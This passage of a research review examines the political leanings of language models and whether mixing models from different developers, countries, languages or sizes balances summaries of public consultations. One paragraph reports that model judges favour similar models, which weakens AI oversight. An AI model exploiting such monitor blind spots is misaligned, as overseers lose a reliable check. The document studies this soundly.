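The phrase count is better at ranking texts than at showing how far a model is from neutral. When Rozado applied it to 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. But he points out that phrases favoured by Democrats may be more common in everyday English. A model he deliberately trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. If everyday English explains this, a neutral model would appear to lean left.

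His combined index doesn't resolve the problem. To put the four methods on one scale, he standardised each score against the other tested models' scores. The index can therefore rank the models from most to least left-leaning, but like Buyl and colleagues' scale, it has no zero that represents political neutrality.

Models may also be poor judges of slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. If GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake with policy recommendations, it would have exaggerated the shared lean. But the *Post*'s reporter and the American readers also placed most models on the left, so the general direction of the lean doesn't depend on using models as judges.

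### When models have to decide

All these tests ask about policies in general terms. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared a questionnaire of this kind with actual decisions. Barmettler gave a large set of models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss candidates answer before an election. The 66 models that gave usable answers all fell in a narrow region to the left of the centre of parliament. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did, scoring 92.3 out of 100 compared with 88.6 for the politicians.

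He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals put to federal referendums between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no on each. Gemini refused to answer almost every time, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, they had generally agreed most with the left-wing Social Democrats and Greens. In the referendums, most of them voted more often with the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the FDP by 6.

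Moving from four possible answers to two accounts for part of the fall, but Barmettler argues that it can't explain why the order of the parties changed. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the results in their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 98 per cent of the referendums, and a model that repeated known outcomes would side with whichever parties usually win. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but he had few of these to test.

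His preferred explanation is that some models resist change. Grok voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The left-wing parties recommend change more often than the others, so a model that mostly votes no will often vote against their recommendations even if it has no preference for the right. A pool with several models like this could be balanced between left and right and still favour the status quo.

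Mistral is particularly hard to balance in a pool because no single number describes its lean, so a department could not use one to choose an offsetting model. For 31 propositions in the Swedish study, most of Mistral Large 2512's texts were exclusively in favour, and it never wrote mainly against a proposition. When the same version answered the Swiss referendum questions in German, it voted no 83 per cent of the time. In Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages, it refused to answer 42 per cent of the questions and voted yes on 82 per cent of the rest. GPT-5.4, by contrast, gave the same answer in all four languages 98 per cent of the time.

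### Surveys, bills and court cases

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States. They asked models to answer 46 policy questions from a national voter survey, vote on 1,221 congressional bills, and rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases. On the survey questions, all 41 models in the analysis were on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. On the bills, the models' positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. In the court cases, most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often, partly because many cases end in near-unanimous decisions.

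To measure consistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 or −1 according to the political side it matched, and calculated the variance, which is 0 for a model that always takes the same side and 1 for a model that splits evenly. The variance averaged 0.60 on the survey, and its median was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases. The researchers conclude that models take sides consistently on surveys but not when voting on bills and cases.

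The figures support this more clearly for cases than for bills. The variance of 0.60 on survey questions means that about 82 of 100 answers fall on one side. The variance of 0.66 on bills means about 79, and the 0.99 on cases means 55. The typical model was almost as one-sided on bills as on survey questions. It looks scattered on bills mainly in comparison with members of Congress, who sided with their own party about 95 per cent of the time on the same measure.

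The researchers think the votes scatter because the text of a bill or a court case rarely makes clear which side is liberal and which is conservative. If so, a model may appear balanced on court cases only because it doesn't detect the politics in them. Public comments often reveal which side their authors are on, so balance on court cases gives little reason to expect balance in a consultation.

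Aldahoul and colleagues also tested ordinary use. They gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and three other models judged all the answers, including ChatGPT's original ones. Across 883 conversations, the share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6 percentage points for ChatGPT's original answers, 7 for Grok, 13 for DeepSeek, 15 for Claude, 18 for Alibaba's Qwen and 24 for Mistral, an average of about 14. Most answers were neutral, however, so the lean was much smaller than in the *Post*'s test. The three judges also agreed only modestly, so the differences between models are rather uncertain.

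### Can published rankings balance a pool?

Four of the tests show that the rankings are too unstable for a department to use in choosing models whose slants offset one another.

| Developer | *Post* test, 2026 | Swedish writing tasks, 2026 | American readers, 2025 | Rozado's index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left of six | Most often neutral | Most left-leaning of eight companies | GPT-4o 17th of 20 |
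| Google | Joint lowest net score | In the main cluster | Least slanted | Gemini 1.5 Flash last, as most left-leaning |
| xAI | Joint lowest net score | Most distinct, with conservative departures | Second most left-leaning | Grok Beta 2nd |
| DeepSeek | Second furthest left | In the main cluster | Indistinguishable from neutral | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement reflects real change, since the tests used different versions of the models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, may well be more balanced than Gemini 1.5 Flash. But change over time can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test and wrote the most neutral text in the Swedish test, both in mid-2026. Those two tests used different OpenAI models, languages and issues, and left different amounts of space for a second argument.

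Aldahoul and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used the same models throughout. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most liberal on survey questions and among the most conservative on bills. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most conservative on survey questions and among the most liberal on bills. A department that added Phi as a counterweight based on the survey results would have pushed its pool further left on bills.

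The models therefore share a lean only in a limited sense. When they state a view on a general policy question, or write about one unprompted, most are to the left of the benchmarks researchers have used, whether in multiple-choice surveys, short answers or real conversations. The size of the lean varies several-fold with the format, and the order of the models can reverse. On specific decisions, the models may instead favor the status quo or show no clear direction. Equal-weight pools would thus probably keep a left-leaning slant on tasks that resemble opinion questions, but a department can't tell from these tests how large the slant would be on a different task, and none of the tests involved reporting what other people had written.

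## Whether another country or training lineage makes a model independent

A department that can't use published rankings to balance a pool might instead pick models that differ in developer, base model, home country, working language or size, hoping that they make different mistakes. Not all of these differences help, and some help only on certain topics.

### Developer and base model

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. They took answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other by Stanford (Helm, 71 models, 14,042 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong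 options, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, against a third by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

A third dataset uses a task closer to reading public comments. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers correlated the models' deviations from human ratings of the same pairs.

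The table shows which features of two models are associated with shared errors. The first two columns give rates of agreement when both models are wrong, and the third gives correlations. "More accurate" means both models are one standard deviation above average accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Typical pair from different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
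| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.08 | no data | no data |
| Both more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

When two models on Hugging Face both get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 54 per cent of the time if they share a company and architecture, and about 40 per cent if they share neither. Changing both therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much for this agreement as the company does.

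Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is mistaken, two unrelated models could easily choose the same "wrong" answer. The résumé figure has a similar weakness, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But a shared error is a problem for a pool whatever its cause.

Models from different companies can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Architecture is only a rough guide to lineage, because a developer can train a new model from scratch using a published design.

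Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity and also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of the questions (81 per cent where both are right and 1 per cent where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is the 9 points of extra agreement divided by the 18 points possible, or 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two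 models that assign 51 and 49 per cent to "yes" don't count as opposites.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, the kind a department would use. A preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

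A department therefore has to trade accuracy against independence. If it picks the most accurate model from each developer, the models' remaining errors are likely to overlap. A weaker model might misread different comments, but it would also make more errors overall.

The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time, but a more accurate Llama model to be right 67 per cent of the time. A second company's model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

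### Political preferences across model families

Shared errors on factual questions don't prove a shared political lean. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer more direct evidence on politics, from an experiment about peer pressure. They put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave them two opposing opinions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights". One copy at a time saw which opinion each of the others supported and then chose one itself. For almost all models and topics, the same formula fitted the results:

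> probability of choosing the first opinion = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (all support the second opinion) to +1 (all support the first). The function tanh converts any number into one between −1 and +1. β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own preference. If h is 0.3, the model chooses each side equally often when m is −0.3, that is, when 65 per cent of the group supports the second opinion. A larger h requires a larger opposing majority to offset it.

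The researchers estimated h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, then correlated these estimates between models. Most correlations were positive, so the models tended to share preferences across topics. For instance, groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B and groups of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. Models from the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma, tended to correlate more strongly than models from different providers.

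A separate lineage therefore seems to give a model some political independence, though the evidence is narrow. The nine models came from only four companies: Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some pairs, such as "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic", are partly factual, so agreement on them may reflect accuracy rather than shared slant. The correlations also don't show how far the models are from a neutral point.

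### Country: foreign affairs

Models from different countries differ most clearly on international politics. Buyl and colleagues compared how Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English described political figures. The figures that the American models described more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those that the Chinese models described more favourably were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison varies both country and language, it overstates what a department would gain by adding a Chinese model and using it in English. However, Buyl and colleagues also found regional differences when they averaged over languages.

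Naming a policy's supporter can also change how a model rates it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate international economic and security policies, and randomly described each policy as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies substantially lower when the supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek was the main exception. When Chupilkin asked for reasons, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risks such as surveillance.

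This could matter in a consultation such as one on whether to ban foreign suppliers from the mobile phone network, where some responses will come from the suppliers. If the three Western models discounted those responses, DeepSeek could offset part of the slant. But Chupilkin tested ratings, not summaries of what supporters said.

Even on geopolitics, "Chinese" is too broad a category for choosing a model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured whether models favoured China over other countries. Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over the United States (+4.34) and Japan (+4.39), but much less over Indonesia (+0.78). Baichuan 2 favoured China over Venezuela and Indonesia, but on average slightly favoured Western countries over China. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that, among the Chinese models, Alibaba's and Baidu's differed most in how they treated figures who supported the West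 and figures who supported China and Russia. They suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

### Country: economic and social questions

Most consultations deal with domestic matters such as housing, tax or health, where a model's country of origin seems to matter much less. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on morals and values, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

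Barmettler also found no national pattern on Swiss policy questions. His 66 models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, and neither country (p = 0.872) nor open release predicted their position. He calls the variety on the market a "diversity illusion". His test could have missed small effects, and because he asked the questions only in German, it doesn't rule out larger differences in Chinese.

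The models were significantly to the left of parliament in nine of 13 policy areas, all except foreign policy, security, ethics, and democracy and the media. This is consistent with a shared lean that is strongest on domestic questions, although the models could still agree with one another in the four areas where they showed no significant lean.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* also found no significant association between region and ideology, and in the Swedish writing tasks China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral were in the same cluster as Claude and Gemini. A third study, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), reports that origin makes no difference, but its evidence is weak. It put the 38 statements of Germany's voting advice tool, the Wahl-O-Mat, to seven open models, yet its conclusion about origin is based on one American model, Simplescaling S1, and one Chinese model,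 DeepSeek R1. The two differed by 1.8 points on a scale where 100 is the far left of parliament. They may also have been built on the same model, since S1's American developers used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as did DeepSeek for the 32-billion-parameter version of R1, which may be the version the researchers tested.

The main evidence against this pattern comes from models built for Arabic speakers. Buyl and colleagues found that these models rated figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights less favourably than Western models did. These issues all matter in domestic politics, so adding such models could widen a pool's political range. But the two in the study, Jais and Silma, were much smaller than the leading American and Chinese models, and a department would have to check whether they read the comments it receives accurately enough. Models that rate political figures differently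 also may not take opposite sides on a rent cap.

### The language of the prompt

A department could also try to create diversity within one model by giving it instructions in several languages. Among Western European languages, this achieves little. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) presented 239 policy statements to 15 models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They excluded models whose answers changed too much with the wording of the prompt, which left six. Overall, these models' answers did not differ significantly between English and the other four languages. They did differ on a few topics. For example, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

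Similar answers in five languages could still come from separate sets of opinions that happen to match. To test this, the researchers trained two models towards the left or the right, using only English text from party manifestos. If the opinions were separate for each language, only the English answers should have changed, but the answers shifted almost equally in all five languages.

The result may not extend to other languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that scores economic and social views separately. Every model's answers differed significantly between languages. For Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed on social questions and 44 on economic ones. Answers in Persian, Polish, Slovenian and Turkish often departed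 from the general lean to the left. The smaller Aya model's answers in Turkish were on the authoritarian right.

Some of these differences could come from poor language skills, since Aya Expanse 32B gave far more unusable answers in Persian than in English. Poor language skills can't explain all of them, because Qwen 3 32B gave almost no unusable answers and still differed between many languages. But they make varying the prompt language a risky way to balance a pool. A Turkish prompt might move a model to the right because the model has learned different political associations in Turkish or because it processes Turkish less accurately, and only the first kind of shift would be useful.

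The direction of the change also differs between studies. Exler and colleagues found that models leaned slightly further left in English (average score 15.0) than in German (13.5). *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an earlier test by members of the same group in which answers were more partisan in German than in English.

### Size

Smaller models tend to score closer to the political centre. In Exler and colleagues' study, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 9 points left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14, and larger ones averaged 22. Gurgurov and colleagues found the same trend in three model families.

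This suggests mixing small models into a pool to reduce its political lean. However, a score near the centre can mean either balanced views or inconsistent answers, because a model that answered a questionnaire at random would usually score near the middle. The smaller Aya model's results varied considerably around their average, falling in different political quadrants depending on the language, whereas nearly all the larger model's results were on the libertarian left.

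A model that labels comments at random slants a consultation's results against the majority. If 60 of 100 comments support a proposal and the model labels each one as for or against at random, it will report about 50 in support, 10 too few. Adding such a model to a left-leaning pool might bring the pool closer to the benchmark in one consultation and push it further away in the next, depending on which side had more supporters.

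### Why separate developers might arrive at the same lean

Models from separate companies could share a political slant because their developers use similar web text, reward similar answers or train on other models' outputs. The evidence is best for the second cause. Developers commonly collect human judgements of which answers are better and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers to guide the language model's training. Suyash Fulay of MIT and colleagues tested three open reward models on more than 13,000 political statements. Communications of the ACM reports that left-leaning statements received higher scores. The team then trained other reward models on factual and scientific datasets from which they had removed the small amount of explicitly political content. These models also favoured left-leaning statements.

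That shows a lean in some of the tools developers use, and suggests that removing political opinions from the training data may not prevent it. It doesn't show that the private reward models at OpenAI or Google lean the same way. Other evidence also points to this stage of training. Barmettler cites research in which base models started near the centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. The English manifesto experiment shows that training on preferences can move a model's politics in either direction. *It's the humans, not the data* also attributes geopolitical bias to this later training, which might explain why Chinese companies' models differ from one another on China.

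The role of web text is less certain. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the correlations between their models to overlapping text and similar training goals, but they didn't test either explanation. Barmettler argues the opposite from his Swiss results, saying that if Chinese and Western models give similar answers in German, their initial training text is unlikely to be the cause. This doesn't follow if the companies collected much of the same German text from the web. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary the text while keeping later training fixed, but commercial developers rarely disclose enough about either for outsiders to do this.

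Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, could plausibly spread the teacher's political lean to models from several companies, but none of these studies tests whether it does. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but this doesn't exclude models trained on another developer's outputs. A department that wants separate lineages would therefore have to ask suppliers which base models and teachers they used.

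## Whether the shared lean carries over into summaries of what people said

A model's political lean may not carry over into its summaries, because the model is summarising other people's views and doesn't need to supply its own. Opinion tests therefore can't show whether models slant their summaries or whether they slant them in the same direction, and whether pooling helps with summaries depends on both.

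### News summaries from balanced sources

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 freely available models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. They collected 742 news articles on 181 events that left-wing, centrist and right-wing American outlets had all covered, and asked each model to combine the articles on an event into one summary. In one test they used equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, in random order. A classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the politics of news articles, then estimated how much of the output leaned each way. An unbiased model should score about 33 per cent for each leaning.

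The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is the left share minus the right share, so a plus sign means a slant to the left.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4 | 21.1 | 37.5 | +3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3 | 7.2 | 62.5 | −32.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8 | 18.0 | 55.3 | −28.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 | −40.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7 | 19.9 | 49.5 | −18.8 |
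| Llama 3 3B | 37.4 | 6.2 | 56.4 | −19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 6.8 | 54.0 | −14.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2 | 5.3 | 56.4 | −18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3 | 4.1 | 47.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 8.2 | 47.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6 | 5.5 | 48.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 | −24.5 |

These results are the best case for pooling, because the models fall on both sides of the benchmark. Qwen2.5 1.5B is 14.7 points to the left of it and Llama 3 8B is 14.8 points to the right. If a department printed these two models' summaries side by side at equal length, about 47 per cent of the text would lean left and 47 per cent would lean right.

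The same reader would get less than 7 per cent centrist text instead of 33 per cent, but a department that checked only the balance between left and right would call the pair neutral. All 13 models underrepresent the centre, giving it at most 22 per cent, so no average of them can exceed that share.

The cancellation also relies on a weak model. Only three of the 13 models scored further left than right. All three have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and only Qwen2.5 1.5B leaned left by more than 4 points. It also had the second-lowest score for factual consistency with the articles. (Huang and colleagues also call the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen left-leaning because their left share is well above a third, but their right share is too.) A department would more likely choose the largest model from each family, and those three all lean right, by 28 points on average. The medium-sized models that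 Huang and colleagues recommend, such as Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also all lean right, by 16 points on average.

Huang and colleagues also tried selecting one summary instead of combining several. The largest model in each family compared summaries from the other models in its family, two at a time, to pick the fairest. With Llama, this made the shares of left, centre and right more equal. With Qwen it changed little, and with Gemma it worsened results on most of the study's fairness measures.

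Tests of how models answer political questions have placed most of them on the left, but ten of these 13 models produced summaries that scored to the right. The ten include Gemma 3 27B and the 8B version of Llama, which both favoured "gender self-identification" in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. However, one pair of opinions is weak evidence about a model's politics.

### What the classifier can and can't measure

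Huang and colleagues used AllSides, a service that rates the political bias of publishers, for the articles and the classifier for the summaries. The size of the slants therefore depends on the 33 per cent benchmark, which assumes that the classifier would also split the original articles into equal thirds.

Suppose it scored the balanced articles 14 points to the right. The average of the 13 models, which is 14 points to the right, would then be neutral. Five models would lean left and eight would lean right, and the pair that looked perfectly balanced would lean 14 points left. The differences between models are more reliable, because a misplaced zero shifts every model's score equally. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 27B are 55 points apart wherever the zero is. The scores are good evidence that the models slant news differently, but weaker evidence that any particular pool of them would be balanced.

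The apparent loss of centrist reporting is also open to doubt. Much of what a centrist outlet reports consists of facts that left-wing and right-wing outlets report too. A model that merges the articles will state each fact once, and the classifier must then assign the merged text to one of three categories, so some centrist reporting might remain in the text but be labelled left or right. Publisher ratings are also only a rough guide to the slant of a single article, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Running the classifier on the original articles would show how much of the loss is real.

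### An earlier test of "neutral" summaries

Two years earlier, a larger study had found a slant in the opposite direction. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) had four models summarize 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The models, all now obsolete, were LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2. Each wrote three summaries of every article: one with no political instruction, one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

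The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones. For example, if a classifier can pick out the Republican versions 65 per cent of the time but the Democratic versions only 60 per cent of the time, the default summaries are more like the Democratic ones, and the model gets a score of −5. Of the 20 scores (four models on five issues), 18 were on the Democratic side. All 20 averaged −2.8, and ranged from −9.5 for PaLM 2 on guns to +1.3 for Vicuna on the same issue.

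This score doesn't measure a summary's slant relative to the articles it summarises. If the articles were closer to the Democratic position, a faithful summary would be too. A model might also exaggerate more when it writes for Republicans, which would make those summaries easier to recognise even if the default summaries were balanced.

To find out whether the models had the same habits, Vijay and colleagues took classifiers trained on one model's summaries and tested them on the other three models' summaries. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

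| Default summaries compared with | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic summaries | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| Republican summaries | 58.0% | 53.5% |

About half of the classifiers' small advantage over guessing carried over to other models. Vijay and colleagues take this as a sign of "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that different models have converged on the same biases. But the classifiers were barely better than guessing even on the model they were trained on, so the result could reflect anything from a weak common slant to a few shared stock phrases. They also report a 55 per cent overlap in the words most typical of Democratic summaries, but this includes each model's perfect overlap with itself. Without those comparisons, the overlap is about 41 per cent. Both figures describe text that the models were asked to write for one party.

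The 2024 and 2026 studies used different models, articles and scoring, so comparing them doesn't establish that summaries have moved from left to right. Together they show that whether researchers find a left or right slant can depend on how they measure it, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing models to offset each other.

### Unusual opinions in public deliberations

News articles are longer and more polished than public comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used text much closer to a consultation. It collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all, covering topics such as refugees, health insurance and tipping. Eighteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then summarised the opinions.

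To score the summaries, the researchers recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

Software placed opinions with similar content near one another and flagged those with few close neighbours as minority opinions. On a question about the Trump administration's tariffs, for example, it flagged the most unusual tenth of comments from people who expected a positive effect, and did the same for those who expected a negative effect and those in between. One flagged comment argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. "Minority" here therefore means an unusual argument within a position, not the less popular position.

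All 18 models represented these opinions less well than other opinions. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040, compared with about 0.001 when the researchers picked opinions at random. The gap is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best and worst models differ by only 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represent opinions in general.

For each of two questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes were again less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The software had not flagged most of these people, and many held fairly common views but expressed them with uncertainty.

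Pooling is unlikely to close this gap by averaging, because all 18 models show it in the same direction and by similar amounts. But part of the gap may not be an error. A summary that gives views space in proportion to how common they are should give very little to an argument that one person in 300 makes, and that person will rightly find the summary less representative than someone with a common view does. The scoring model could also contribute to the gap. Its predictions correlate with people's own ratings at only about 0.5, and if it learned mostly from typical opinions, it may be worse at recognising an unusual one in a summary. The comparison with random opinions rules out an effect of group size, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations.

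A summary can include minority views if the process allows for them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" drafted statements for groups drawn from 5,734 UK residents. The revised statements incorporated the minority's criticisms, although participants' own views still tended to move towards the majority's.

### Speakers left out of parliamentary summaries

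The clearest sign of a shared political slant comes from a study of the European Parliament. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise plenary debates, then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. Ordinary measures of summary quality are poorly suited to checking how speakers are represented, because they can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support, as long as the rest of the content matches.

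All five models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better than those from right-of-centre parties. This was mainly because the summaries tended to leave out more of what right-of-centre speakers said, but they didn't misreport them much more often. The summaries also tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully.

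Arguments left out of a consultation summary are easy to miss. An official can check a doubtful claim in the summary against the original comments, but won't notice a missing argument without reading those comments. Comparing several models' summaries would help only if at least one of them included the argument.

The three gaps could be linked. If right-of-centre members spoke more often in the middle of debates, a model that ignored the middle would appear to favour the left. Cunningham and colleagues tested a method in which the model first summarises each speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combines the results. This greatly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle, but the partisan gap persisted, so speaking order probably isn't its main cause. The language gap also persisted, so language remains a possible explanation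 for the partisan gap. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference.

Two of the other studies found no effect of position. Huang and colleagues put a left, centre or right article first and compared the results with those from a random order. None of their 195 statistical tests was significant, but their inputs were short, with no more than nine articles and fewer than 5,000 words. In the deliberation study, two models summarised up to 1,000 comments without favouring any part of the list. Summarising a debate is harder because the model has to keep track of who said what.

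Where a comment's position in the list does matter, shuffling the comments between passes, as the Department for Transport's tool does, is a better remedy than adding models. If five models all underrepresent comments in the middle and process them in the same order, they will underrepresent the same people. Shuffling doesn't help with a partisan gap, because a comment's political side doesn't depend on its position.

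### Predicting choices that people didn't state

Some researchers want models to predict what people would choose on questions they did not write about. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on half the volunteers' choices, along with details such as age, education and political orientation, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model, Llama 2 7B, was right 77 per cent of the time.

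All six models predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurately for college-educated people than for others. Three of the six were slightly more accurate for younger people, and the results by sex were mixed. The volunteers included more liberals than conservatives, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group for these comparisons.

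A model that predicts one group's choices less accurately than another's can slant the total even if its errors favour neither side. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives choose between two proposals. Eighty of the liberals prefer the first and 80 of the conservatives prefer the second, which makes a tie. A model predicts each liberal's choice correctly 80 per cent of the time and each conservative's 65 per cent of the time, whichever proposal they prefer. It will record 68 liberals and 41 conservatives for the first proposal, turning the tie into a 109 to 91 win for that proposal. The conservatives lose because the model's errors shrink their majority more than the liberals'.

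If six models all had this gap, averaging their predictions would keep it. A majority vote would reduce it if the models were wrong about different people, but they may have been wrong about the same people because all six learned from the same volunteers. Conservatives in this sample may also have been harder to predict from their age, education and politics because they disagreed more among themselves. If so, the gap comes from the data, and any model would have it.

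The predictions were still useful overall. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a dissertation that includes the Brazilian study, reports that the choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. A department could get a better estimate of the whole group's preferences this way and still represent conservatives less well than liberals.

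### Political errors and errors that fall unevenly

An error is political if it depends on which side a comment takes. A department could test for this by rewriting every comment to take the opposite side, keeping its length, style, language and place in the list, and then having the model summarise both sets. If the left gains space in both summaries, the model favours the left. If the left gains space in one summary and the right gains it in the other, the model favours some other feature of the comments, such as a confident tone or a familiar argument.

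None of these studies included that test, but some came closer than others. The deliberation researchers looked for unusual opinions within each position on tariffs, so the position alone can't explain the disadvantage they found there. The partisan gap in the European Parliament is more likely to be a political error, since it remained after most of the effect of speaking order was gone. But the gap could also arise because left-of-centre and right-of-centre members speak different languages or argue differently.

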